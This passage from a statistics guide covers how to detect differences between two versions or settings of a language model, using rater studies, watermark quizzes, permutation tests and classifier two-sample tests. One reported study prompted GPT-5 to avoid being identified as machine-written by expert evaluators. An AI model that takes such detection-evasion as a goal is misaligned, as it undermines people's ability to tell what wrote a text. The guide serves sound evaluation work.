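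These simulations measured how well models predicted people's ratings, which is a different problem from testing whether two conditions of one model differ in average quality. The advice to collect ten or more ratings does not apply to that test, but it does apply to testing whether the new version's answers are more divisive.

### Raters who judge many outputs

The calculations so far assume that errors in different ratings are independent. They usually aren't, because one person rates many outputs and may be strict or lenient with all of them. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real ratings with and without keeping track of who gave them.

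Ignoring the raters' identities made differences look more certain than they were. For online comments that people rated for toxicity in batches of 20, significance on one measure required 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. They tried only a few totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold.

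The best number of ratings per comment also depended on the measure. When the researchers kept the batches together, one rating was still best for accuracy, which was based on majority votes. The best number rose from 9 to 20 for a measure of how closely the models matched the spread of ratings. In a separate set of 350 chatbot conversations, 40 ratings per conversation worked best for accuracy, so few ratings aren't always best for a measure based on majority votes.

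When comparing two conditions, how raters are assigned can matter more than how many ratings are collected. Suppose that ten people rate only condition A, ten others rate only condition B, and differences in how strict the raters are account for 5 percent of the variance in ratings. Even if each person rated an unlimited number of outputs, the data would be worth no more than 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, independent ratings per condition, which is fewer than the 981 needed in the example above.

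Differences in strictness cancel out if every rater judges equal numbers of outputs from both conditions without knowing which is which, because a strict rater then lowers both averages equally. Raters may still differ in taste, with some liking a warmer tone and others disliking it. If the tester wants to know what users in general prefer, only more raters can reduce the uncertainty these differences cause.

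Lee tested for dependence between Arena votes on the same prompt and found almost none. But nearly every vote for a given pair of models came from a different prompt, so there was hardly any such dependence to find. Lee did not test for dependence between votes cast by the same person.

### Giving both conditions the same prompts

Some prompts lead to long answers, or to wrong ones, whichever version receives them. If the tester gives both versions the same prompts and compares the two scores on each, this shared variation cancels. When the two versions' scores on the same prompt have a correlation of r, a test of the differences needs

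n prompts ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r)/d²

At a d of 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed from 392 to 196, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 78. Correlation also helps in side-by-side comparisons. With perfect raters, a correlation of 0.5 raises the better condition's win rate from 55.6 to 57.9 percent, which reduces the number of judgements needed from about 830 to about 420.

Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five open models, using their published answers to four standard tests. Pairing the answers by question reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one model probably succeed and fail on the same questions more often than models from different companies do, so pairing their answers could reduce the number further.

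It is also easy to miscalculate the sample size for a paired test. Some formulas use the variance under only one condition, and a user may multiply the result by 1 − r to adjust for pairing. Kotawala shows that for small differences this gives only half the correct number, because the variance of the difference between two scores includes the variance of both. For success rates of 65 and 60 percent with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 prompts when the correct number is 1,028. A test with 515 prompts would have about 51 percent power instead of 80. Kotawala doesn't establish how often published studies make this mistake. A tester can check a calculator by entering the same two success rates without pairing, which should give about 1,470 per condition.

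If good prompts are scarce, the tester can draw several outputs from each version on every prompt. How well this works depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. Suppose that d is 0.2 and that half the variance in scores comes from random variation between answers to the same prompt. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, the tester needs 198 prompts with one output per version, or 51 with four. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the tester needs 245 prompts with one output per version, or 98 with four, and would still need 49 with unlimited outputs.

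### Prompts that resemble one another

Prompts can also overlap in what they test. A hundred arithmetic problems that differ only in their names and numbers reveal less than a hundred unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. The required sample grows by the same factor.

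*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small language model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When each draw of 100 problems used 100 different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. When each draw used only 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

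The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was typically about 0.03. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu predicted the typical loss in precision to within 3 percent using results from ten earlier systems, so a tester may be able to plan from old evaluations without running a pilot.

Those figures describe the score of one model. A paired comparison depends on the correlation between *differences* in score, and much of the similarity within a group may cancel. The correlation that remains can still matter if the groups are large. Kotawala compared highly ranked models on a test with 14 subjects and an average of 859 questions per subject. For most pairs the correlation was tiny (median 0.001), but for one pair it was 0.036 because the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects.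 That raised the required sample from 432 questions to 13,621, more than the test contains.

The correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range that users might ask about. If the tester cares only about these 14 and fixes the share of questions from each, differences between subjects don't add uncertainty. In another of Qiu's experiments, which grouped questions by combination of subject and difficulty, keeping the same mix of groups in every sample removed the extra variation.

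### Testing several qualities or checking early

A tester who compares ten qualities, such as length, warmth and accuracy, each at the 5 percent level, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the conditions are identical. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With ten tests, the sample needed to detect a d of 0.2 rises from 392 to about 670 outputs per condition. With 40 tests, Kotawala calculates that the required sample is 2.11 times as large as for a single test. A tester who names one main measure in advance does not need the larger sample, and can treat the other measures as leads for a later test.

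Checking the results after every batch and stopping at the first significant one also produces extra false alarms. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis of the 12,032-question test, this requirement roughly doubled the sample needed for a given gap. The tester can stop early if the difference appears quickly, but may have to continue for longer than with a single test at the end. For a simulated gap of 2.4 percentage points, the single test needs 2,362 questions, while the sequential test found the gap after about 1,000 to 5,000.

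## Asking people to tell the conditions apart

A tester also has to decide what to ask the raters. The format of the question affects which differences raters can detect, and some formats need hundreds of times as many judgements as others.

### Choosing a question

In the simplest test, a rater sees one output and says whether it came from condition A or B. In other versions, the rater sees one output from each condition and picks the one from B, or sees three outputs and picks the only one from B. In all three tests, the rater needs some idea of how B's outputs differ from A's.

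Two other formats don't require this. In an odd-one-out test, the rater sees three outputs, two of them from the same condition, and tries to pick the one from the other condition. In a same-or-different test, the rater sees two outputs and says whether they share a condition. Both formats are very insensitive to small differences, even though they seem ideal for finding an unknown change.

The table assumes that raters' impressions of the outputs, such as how warm they seem, follow bell curves whose averages are d′ standard deviations apart. The last column shows how many judgements a test needs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d′ of 0.2.

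| Task | Chance | Correct at d′ = 0.2 | Correct at d′ = 1 | Judgements at d′ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the condition of one output | 50% | 54.0% | 69.1% | 1,240 |
| Find the output from B among two | 50% | 55.6% | 76.0% | 620 |
| Find the output from B among three | 33.3% | 39.1% | 63.4% | 530 |
| Pick the odd one out of three | 33.3% | 33.7% | 41.8% | 130,000 |
| Same condition or different? | 50% | 50.3% | 57.3% | 195,000 |

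The odd-one-out figures are for a rater who picks the output that seems farthest from the other two. This works badly because two outputs from the same condition also differ, by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. When the conditions are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the output that stands out is usually just an unusual example of its condition. Food scientists often use odd-one-out tests, but they work with samples of the same drink that taste nearly alike, and two answers from the same model may be very different.

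In a same-or-different test, the best strategy, even for a rater who knows both conditions well, is to guess the condition of each output and answer "same" if the guesses match. The answer is right when both guesses are right or both are wrong. At a d′ of 0.2, each guess is right about 54 percent of the time, so the answer is right 0.54² + 0.46², or 50.3 percent, of the time. It is therefore usually better to first find out how the conditions might differ, for instance by reading some outputs from each, and then test that difference on new outputs with one of the first three formats.

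Asking raters to name the condition behind each output takes twice as many judgements as asking them to choose between two outputs, but they read about 1,240 outputs either way. Choosing between two has the advantage that raters can't favour one condition's name. The evaluators in the game-theory study by Golub and colleagues, for example, called about 56 percent of the problems human-written when only half were. Raters choosing between two outputs may still favour the one on the left, but the tester can cancel that bias by randomising the sides.

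A tester can also ask for ratings on a scale and compare the averages. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated whether news texts came from a person or a machine. The average ratings of human texts and of texts by six language models differed by a d of 0.04, which was not significant. With about 2,300 ratings split evenly between human and machine texts, such a test has 80 percent power to detect a d of about 0.12. If the ratings depend on one another, the difference must be larger for the test to have the same power. Ratings cover only the quality the tester asks about, so raters who score warmth may overlook a change in accuracy.

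### What a preference can miss

Asking which output people prefer is useful for deciding which version to release, but it's a poor way to find out whether they can tell the versions apart. Suppose a new version writes much shorter answers, and half the raters like this and half dislike it. Every rater notices the change, yet each version wins 50 percent of the comparisons. Raters may also notice a change but not care about it, and so choose for some other reason or declare a tie.

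A preference also doesn't show what the raters noticed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's output to that of the newer GPT-4o, which surprised the researchers. They asked evaluators to write down any differences they saw from a reference answer on 60 conversational turns where the two models had received different scores. The evaluators found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. This plausibly explains the preference, but the researchers picked only turns with different scores, so the exercise can't show how common these differences were overall.

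Preferences can also depend on which of a model's possible answers the rater sees. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) showed raters five pairs of summaries of the same text, with new summaries from the same two models in each pair. For 100 news articles, raters picked the same model in all five pairs only 46 percent of the time.

A rater who guessed and never declared a tie would have only a 6 percent chance of picking the same model in all five comparisons. For a rater who truly favoured one model in 80 percent of pairs, the chance would still be only 33 percent, because five comparisons can easily include an exception.

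Ghosh and colleagues proposed a way to predict which prompts will produce consistent preferences. For each prompt, they drew five outputs from each model and used an automatic measure of text similarity to calculate

separability = the higher of the two models' average similarity within its own outputs − average similarity between the two models' outputs

If model A's outputs have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, model B's have 0.6, and the similarity between A's and B's is 0.5, separability is 0.3. Separability is low when the two models write much the same thing, or when both vary so much that two outputs from one model differ as much as outputs from different models.

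The researchers then collected 600 sets of five judgements from 30 raters. A set was inconsistent if the rater preferred each model at least once. Most sets were inconsistent when separability was below about 0.2, and fewer than half were at around 0.4. Separability also varied by task. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B, a small open model, averaged 0.21 on news articles and 0.31 on dialogues.

Someone comparing two versions of a model can calculate separability before paying any raters, then show the raters more of the prompts with high separability. Ghosh and colleagues warn against dropping the other prompts altogether, since they can still contain valuable information. Because the formula takes the higher of two noisy estimates, two identical versions will tend to score slightly above zero when there are only five outputs per version. The tester can find out how far above zero by splitting one version's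 outputs into two sets and comparing them. Separability also depends on the measure of similarity. If the measure compares meanings, separability may be low for two versions that differ mainly in tone.

### Instructions, examples and payment

Raters do better if they know what to look for, but studies disagree about how much better. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment with GPT-2. Online workers were right about 50 percent of the time, even on the longest passages. The researchers then went through ten examples with a group of university students, who averaged 71 percent on the same task.

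The examples may also have corrected a bias toward answering "human". Half the passages were human-written, but more than 70 percent of the online workers' "definitely" answers were "definitely human", compared with 52 percent of the students'. However, the difference may be partly because the students were better or more careful readers to begin with.

Training had a smaller effect in a 2021 study of GPT-3 by Clark and colleagues. Guidelines, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons raised accuracy only from chance to 55 percent, according to *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025). Both experiments compared people's writing with a model's. A tester comparing two versions of one model can produce as many labelled examples as the raters want and tell them after each practice answer whether they were right.

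Raters' accuracy can also change during a session. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, then declined after about 30 as participants increasingly answered "fake". Golub and colleagues found no order effect over 40 problems. A session with some practice items and perhaps 30 scored ones, in a different random order for each rater, would allow for both findings.

Paying raters for correct answers gives them a reason to try, but it doesn't help if they can't tell the conditions apart. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) reports that participants in a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink still had difficulty identifying AI texts when they had an incentive to be right, particularly when a person had selected the best AI texts beforehand. Golub and colleagues paid evaluators 50 cents for each correct answer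 on top of a fixed fee. An evaluator who improved from 50 to 60 percent on 40 problems would have earned only two dollars more. The median time per problem was 30 seconds, which is short for a game theory question.

### The position of the right answer

An online quiz from September 2026 shows how easily the order of the options can distort a result. Goedecke's *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* describes the quiz, which had ten questions. For each question, readers saw three answers to the same prompt and had to find the one with a watermark, which steers the random choice of words. Qwen3-30B, an open model, wrote all thirty answers, so the quiz compared two conditions of one model.

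The first 278 readers averaged 3.92 correct answers out of ten, compared with 3.33 expected from guessing. A guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(10 × ⅓ × ⅔), or 1.49, so the average of 278 guessers has a standard error of 0.089, and the readers' average was 6.6 standard errors above chance. But the watermarked answer was option A in six of the ten questions, so anyone who chose A every time scored 6. Goedecke concluded that some people had done this, because 51 readers scored exactly 6, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

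If so, they made up about 13 percent of the readers. That would raise the average only to 3.69, which leaves part of the excess unexplained. Others may have chosen A often but not always, or some may have had a slight ability to tell the conditions apart, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

After Goedecke reshuffled the answers, 73 more readers averaged 3.40, close to chance, and he felt confident that people were guessing. With 73 readers the standard error is 0.17 points, so the quiz had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true average of 3.82. That average means finding the watermark 38 percent of the time instead of 33, a d′ of about 0.17. The quiz was more likely to miss anything weaker, so this round could not rule out a small but real ability.

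The quiz later reached about 4,700 responses with an average of 3.44. The excess over chance is now only 0.11 points, but that is 4.9 standard errors. If the total includes the first 278 readers, removing them lowers the average to 3.41, which is still 3.4 standard errors above chance. Goedecke again suggested that some readers had chosen A throughout, which would give a score of 4 after the reshuffle. About 16 percent of readers would have to do this to explain the whole excess, or 11 percent if the total includes the first round. The estimate from the first round was about 13 percent, so the explanation is reasonable. The full table of scores could test it, because about 35 percent of readers should have scored exactly 4 if 16 percent always chose A, compared with 23 percent if everyone guessed.

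Randomising the order separately for each reader would have avoided the problem. A reader who always chose A would then have been right a third of the time on average, the same as someone guessing at random.

### Many judgements of a few outputs

Another weakness of the quiz is that everyone saw the same ten watermarked answers. Some answers look odder than others for reasons unrelated to the watermark, and readers may tend to agree about which. Suppose these differences make the share of readers choosing the watermarked answer vary across questions with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average score on ten questions would then vary by about 0.16 points between sets of questions, however many people took the quiz. An excess of 0.11 points is well within that range.

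The same problem affects the experiment in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026). Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with the help of the same chatbot. Twelve of them saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their work, and nine did not. In each comparison, a judge read one piece from each group and chose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had access to the chatbot. Judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1 percent of 1,999 comparisons. A binomial test, which treats every judgement as an independent coin toss, gives a p-value of 0.0002.

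But the 1,999 judgements concerned only 41 pieces. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose this person's two pieces 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without those two pieces, the figure falls to 52.1 percent, and the same binomial test on the roughly 1,800 remaining comparisons gives a p-value of about 0.07. Tabach points out that judges chose 15 of the 23 pieces by warned writers more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 18 others, so the result doesn't depend on one person alone, although it still depends on only 21 people.

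Tabach also found no clear differences in measurable features such as sentence length and word variety, and concluded that the judges had picked up something these features don't capture. But a comparison of nine writers with twelve has 80 percent power only for effects of about d = 1.2 or larger, so it could have missed fairly large differences in those features.

### Pooling weak judgements with a permutation test

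A permutation test can account for repeated judgements of the same output. Golub and colleagues used one when they compared professors' game-theory problems with GPT-5's.

They collected about 150 problems from courses at five American universities and had GPT-5 write over 100 from a short prompt and over 100 from a long one. In the long prompt, they warned the model that an expert would try to identify its problems and told it to avoid being caught. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, reduced every problem to its mathematical core and rewrote it in a uniform style, so that evaluators would have to judge the content. In a comparison of two versions of one model, this step would remove differences in tone, which may be what the tester wants to find.

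The evaluators were 35 doctoral students in economics and 32 undergraduates who had taken game theory. Each classified 40 problems as human-written or machine-written, for a total of 2,680 classifications. Humans had written about half of the problems. One group saw long-prompt problems with solutions, another saw short-prompt problems with solutions, and the third saw long-prompt problems without solutions. Gemini wrote all the solutions, including those to the professors' problems.

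Individual accuracy ranged from 30 to 70 percent. If everyone had guessed, the lowest and highest scores among 67 people would have been about 32 and 68 percent. A tester who recruited the best scorer as an expert would probably have seen that person's accuracy fall on the next 40 problems.

To test whether the evaluators as a group could detect a difference, the researchers proceeded as follows.

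1. They calculated the share of all 2,680 classifications that were correct, which was 50.9 percent.
2. They left every evaluator's answers as they were but shuffled the labels "human" and "machine" among the problems.
3. They calculated the share of answers that would be correct if the shuffled labels were the true ones.
4. They repeated the shuffle 10,000 times and counted how often it gave an accuracy at least as high as 50.9 percent.

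The p-value is the number of shuffles that matched or exceeded the true accuracy, plus 1, divided by 10,001. If the two kinds of problem have the same distribution, the true labels should do no better than shuffled ones. Each shuffle gives a problem the same new label for everyone who judged it, so the test accounts for evaluators agreeing about particular problems, which a binomial test ignores. Fewer than 2 percent of shuffles did as well as the true labels, giving a p-value of 0.014.

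This result is puzzling because a binomial test on 50.9 percent of 2,680 judgements gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.18. A permutation test that allows for dependence between judgements would normally give weaker evidence than a binomial test, not stronger. The two tests differ here because the shuffled accuracies averaged 48.8 percent instead of 50. Golub and colleagues report this average but don't explain it.

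A likely explanation is that the share of human-written problems in the study differed from the share each evaluator saw. Counting versions with and without solutions separately, the study had 450 problems, of which 180, or 40 percent, were human-written, but each evaluator saw about half of each kind. If the shuffles labelled 40 percent of the problems human, evaluators who answered "human" 56 percent of the time would match the shuffled labels 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.44, or 48.8 percent, of the time. With no skill, they would match the true labels about 50 percent of the time, which is 1.2 percentage points higher.

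Most of the other results fit this explanation. The two kinds of problem were equally common within each of the three groups, and the p-values there are 0.105, 0.404 and 0.488, roughly what a binomial test gives. Combining the two groups that saw solutions lowered the p-value to 0.002, although neither group was close to significance alone. A binomial test on their combined accuracy of 51.2 percent gives about 0.16.

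The strongest human result came from evaluators who saw solutions and had medium or high confidence in their answers. They were right on 53.4 percent of 920 classifications. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0006 for this result in one place and 0.012 in another, and a binomial test gives about 0.02. One figure fits the explanation less well. A head start should have made the permutation test's p-value smaller than the binomial test's, but for confident answers across all three groups it is 0.057, almost the same.

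The evidence that evaluators collectively detected a difference is therefore weaker than the headline p-value suggests. The confident answers may contain a real signal, but testing them was one of a dozen overlapping comparisons. Shuffling labels separately within each group would show how much of the result remains. In general, a tester should shuffle labels the same way the experiment assigned them.

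It is much more certain that the two kinds of problem differ. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on nine measured features, and on problems it had not seen, it was right 70 percent of the time for the long prompt and 67 percent for the short one. The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. This ratio was 2.27 for the professors' problems, 1.96 for the short prompt and 1.66 for the long one. The instruction to avoid detection, if anything, made GPT-5's problems easier to identify.

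The evaluators who saw solutions could have used this ratio too, but they apparently didn't. Their mistakes were mostly machine-written problems judged to be human, whereas the classifier more often made the opposite mistake. The accuracies apply to professors and GPT-5, and two versions of one model may differ less or more than those do. But raters comparing two versions can also miss a real difference by attending to the wrong features.

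### Which raters to choose

Most people are poor at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or an AI, and were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. But averages like this can hide a few people who do far better.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had five annotators each judge 30 human-written articles and 30 by GPT-4o on matching topics. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing. On average, these four recognised 57 percent of the AI articles but also called 52 percent of the human ones AI-written, a d′ of only about 0.13. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience to the fifth, and all of them did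 well. Together, the fifth annotator and the four recruits recognised 93 percent of the AI articles and misjudged 4 percent of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.2.

Nine people are too few to show how common this ability is, but luck can't explain the results. The experts then judged four more sets of 60 articles, including some by other models and some that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. Across all five sets, their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, although they had received no training or feedback. Part of their advantage was knowing which words language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", while the non-experts suspected any unusual word. Confidence was a poor guide to skill, with the non-experts rating their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 and the experts at 4.4.

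Experience with the subject seems to help less than experience with the models. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes an experiment in which Fiedler and Döpke had 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German theses. The lecturers recognised 57 percent of the AI texts and 64 percent of the human ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. Golub and colleagues' doctoral students, who knew game theory well, averaged 49.9 percent.

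Even the experts' ability to detect AI writing depended partly on the model. One expert, who had never used Claude, recognised 97 percent of the GPT-4o articles as AI-written but only 80 percent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and called 30 percent of the human articles in that set AI-written. Another recognised only 17 percent of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. The majority vote still identified 97 percent of them because the other four did well.

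This matters when the two conditions are versions of one model. Knowing that models overuse "crucial" doesn't help if both versions overuse it. The best raters are more likely to be people who have used the old version heavily, but Russell and colleagues didn't test that. A tester can look for good raters by giving many candidates a short test with labelled examples. The best scorers should then take a second test on new outputs, because some will have scored well by luck.

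### Comparing versions and settings of one model

People can respond to a change of setting even when they aren't trying to detect it. Scale AI, a data company that ranks models by users' votes, found that users consistently ranked GPT-5 lower when it was set to think more before answering, with the low setting above medium and medium above high. This suggests that the difference between settings affects users, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have identified the setting. Longer thinking usually means a longer wait, so users could have been reacting to the delay as well as to the answers.

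Ippolito and colleagues compared settings less directly, by testing how well people could distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing under each setting. Raters were right 64 percent of the time when the model could choose only among the 40 most probable words at each step. They were right 77 percent of the time when it could choose from a wider range, probably because unlikely words led to errors in meaning that people notice. A trained classifier was more accurate on the restricted setting, at 88 percent compared with 81 percent on the wider one. Tests with raters and tests with classifiers can therefore give different results about which of two settings has changed a model's output more.

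When raters know which version wrote an answer, their expectations can affect their judgement. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings, hid the models' names in a comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, calling them "Model A" and "Model B" and randomising the labels for each conversation. Evaluators rated 13 qualities, such as tone and emotional intelligence, explained each rating in writing, and gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale. Rating tone separately can reveal a difference in tone even if that difference doesn't affect the overall preference. The answers appeared as the models produced them, so a difference in speed could still have helped evaluators guess which model was which.

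VentureBeat described a website where the public could also compare the two models. It showed visitors pairs of unlabelled answers and told them at the end which model they had chosen more often. Early results posted on social media were split, but people may have been more likely to post results that surprised them. Like Surge AI's evaluators, visitors chose the answers they preferred and did not have to identify which model wrote them.

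## Training a classifier to tell the conditions apart

People comparing two sets of outputs may look at the wrong features, as Golub and colleagues' evaluators apparently did. A tester with a few hundred outputs from each condition can instead train a classifier, which learns which features distinguish them. If the classifier beats guessing on outputs it wasn't trained on, by more than luck would explain, the conditions differ. Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test.

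### The test step by step

Suppose an old and a new version of a model each answer the same 500 prompts once. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a procedure that would take five steps here.

1. Label each of the 1,000 outputs "old" or "new".
2. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping both answers to a prompt together.
3. Train a classifier on the 500 outputs from the first half.
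4. Run it on the 500 outputs from the second half and calculate the share it labels correctly.
5. Check whether that share exceeds 50 percent by more than chance would explain.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab shuffle individual examples in the second step because they assume that all examples are independent. Answers to the same prompt aren't, so it is safer to split by prompt, keeping all the answers to a prompt in the same half. Otherwise, if each version gives several answers to every prompt, a classifier could memorise what each version tends to write about volcanoes, for example, and its accuracy would be higher than it would be on new prompts. If each version gives only one answer per prompt, the accuracy can be too low instead. A classifier whose training half contains only the old version's answer about volcanoes may label anything about volcanoes "old" and then get the new version's answer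 wrong, so it could score below 50 percent even when the two versions are identical.

The simplest method for the last step is a binomial test. The classifier must label at least 269 of the 500 correctly (53.8 percent) for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level. The test is one-sided because only an accuracy above 50 percent counts as evidence of a difference.

A permutation test is usually better. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) describes one that shuffles only the labels of the held-out outputs, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. When both versions answered the same prompts, the shuffle should swap labels only between the two answers to each prompt.

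The binomial and permutation tests can give very different p-values. Suppose the new version ends 2 percent of its answers with a phrase the old one never uses, and is otherwise identical. A classifier that answers "new" when it finds the phrase and "old" otherwise will correctly label all 250 old outputs but only about five of the 250 new ones, for an accuracy of 51 percent. The binomial test gives a p-value of 0.34. The permutation test's result depends only on the five outputs with the phrase. A shuffle labels all five "new" about one time in 32, so the p-value is about 0.03.

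Another permutation test takes more computation because it shuffles the labels before training and trains a new classifier after every shuffle. Ramdas and colleagues preferred this test in their 2016 draft because it tests whether any classifier can learn to separate the conditions, not only whether one particular classifier does. In the paper published in 2021, they prove that both tests keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level. Cross-validation rotates the data so that every output is used for both training and testing. This makes the results for different outputs depend on one another, so retraining is the right choice with cross-validation.

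Whichever test they use, testers should choose the type of classifier using only the training half. Trying ten classifiers on the held-out outputs and reporting the best one makes a false alarm much more likely.

### Dividing outputs between training and testing

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of the test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 + ε and there are n test outputs in total, then at the 5 percent level

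power ≈ Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) ÷ √(0.25 − ε²)]

With 500 test outputs, the test has 80 percent power if the classifier's true accuracy is 55.5 percent. Power increases with both accuracy and the number of test outputs. Because training and test data come from the same set of outputs, using more for training improves the classifier but leaves fewer for testing it.

The table shows this trade-off for 400 outputs per condition. It uses the earlier example of 25 independent features with a combined d of 0.5, where the best possible accuracy is 60 percent. Ramdas and colleagues' formula gives the accuracy that a simple linear classifier reaches after training.

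| Training outputs per condition | Expected accuracy | Test outputs in total | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.1% | 720 | 71% |
| 150 | 56.5% | 500 | 90% |
| 200 | 57.0% | 400 | 88% |
| 300 | 57.7% | 200 | 70% |
| 360 | 57.9% | 80 | 41% |

Training on 360 outputs per condition produces the most accurate classifier but the weakest test, because it leaves so few outputs to test on. Splitting the data in half is close to the best choice here, and Ramdas and colleagues prove that it is the best when differences are very small and spread over many features.

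A more flexible classifier, such as a large neural network, can use patterns that a linear one misses, but it usually needs more training data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant improvement from more flexible classifiers in their experiments.

### The cost of counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it ignores how far each output is from the classifier's threshold. An output just on the "new" side counts as much as one that is unmistakably new.

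The loss is easiest to calculate for a single score that follows bell curves with a d of 0.2. Suppose that the tester already has the perfect threshold, halfway between the two averages, so that accuracy is 54 percent. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power then needs about 970 test outputs in total. Comparing the average scores directly needs only about 620. (The figures in earlier sections are higher because those tests were two-sided.)

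When the averages differ by a small gap of d standard deviations, a test of the classifier's accuracy needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many outputs as a test of the gap itself. The best accuracy exceeds 50 percent by about 0.2 × d, which with N outputs in total is 0.4 × d × √N standard errors. The gap between the averages is 0.5 × d × √N standard errors. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of these figures, so the ratio is about (0.5 ÷ 0.4)².

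Any outputs needed to train the classifier are in addition to the 970. An imperfect threshold also increases the number needed. If the threshold is one standard deviation too high, accuracy falls from 54.0 to 52.4 percent, even though the scores separate the conditions as well as before.

The AUC avoids both problems because it depends on how the classifier ranks the outputs and not on any threshold. Testing whether the AUC exceeds 0.5 is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank test. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) reports that comparing averages is only 1.04 times as efficient as this test when the scores follow bell curves. Testing with the AUC would therefore take about 645 outputs in the example, compared with 970 for accuracy.

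Kübler and colleagues go back to comparing averages, this time of the classifier's scores. They prove that, with equal numbers of outputs from each condition, the score with the most statistical power is the probability that an output came from one of the conditions. Most classifiers estimate this probability before rounding it to a yes or no. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, tests based on the unrounded score did better than tests based on accuracy. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found a similar test to be at least about as powerful as kernel tests, which a later section covers.

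With many features, training accounts for a large share of the outputs a classifier needs. For normal distributions in which the number of features grows along with the number of outputs, Ramdas and colleagues found that the accuracy test is rate-optimal, meaning that as the difference shrinks or the number of features grows, the sample it needs grows at the same rate as the best possible test's. But it needs at least √π, or about 1.77, times as many outputs, including those used for training. In the example with 25 features, a direct test of whether any of the averages differ (Hotelling's test) would reach 90 percent power with about 225 outputs per condition if the correlations were known, compared with 400 for the classifier. The classifier's disadvantage is smaller when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

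Rosenblatt and colleagues derived their much worse figure, at least 6.3 times as many outputs, from a 2016 draft of Ramdas and colleagues' proof, which the 2021 version supersedes. Still, in Rosenblatt and colleagues' simulations of small samples, with 40 examples and 23 features, tests of averages detected differences more often than accuracy tests did. One reason is that accuracy on 40 examples can take only 41 values, so a permutation test's false alarm rate often falls below the 5 percent allowed, which makes the test miss more real differences.

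*Rate-optimality* extends beyond normal distributions. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proves that, for several other families of distributions, suitable classifiers need close to the smallest possible sample size, again ignoring constant factors.

A tester who knows what change to expect, such as shorter answers, should measure it and compare the averages. Ramdas et al. and Kübler et al. both recommend this. A classifier is more useful when there are many outputs and nobody knows what might have changed. For example, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared samples from two distributions that had the same mean and standard deviation but different shapes. The Wilcoxon test did worst, as expected when the averages agree, while a small neural network was among the best methods.

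### When a classifier succeeds for the wrong reason

A significant result means that the two sets of outputs differ in some way. The difference may not be the one the tester was looking for, and it may not even come from the model.

Answer length is a common confound, as in the warmth experiment. To check for it, the tester can train a second classifier on length alone. If that classifier reaches 58 percent accuracy and the full classifier reaches 59, length could account for nearly all of the result. The tester can also compare only answers of similar length, but this may remove part of the change they want to study. For example, a warmer model might write shorter answers because it leaves out qualifications.

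Similarly, if the new version uses more bullet points or bold type, the tester can strip this formatting from both sets, retrain the classifier and see how far its accuracy falls.

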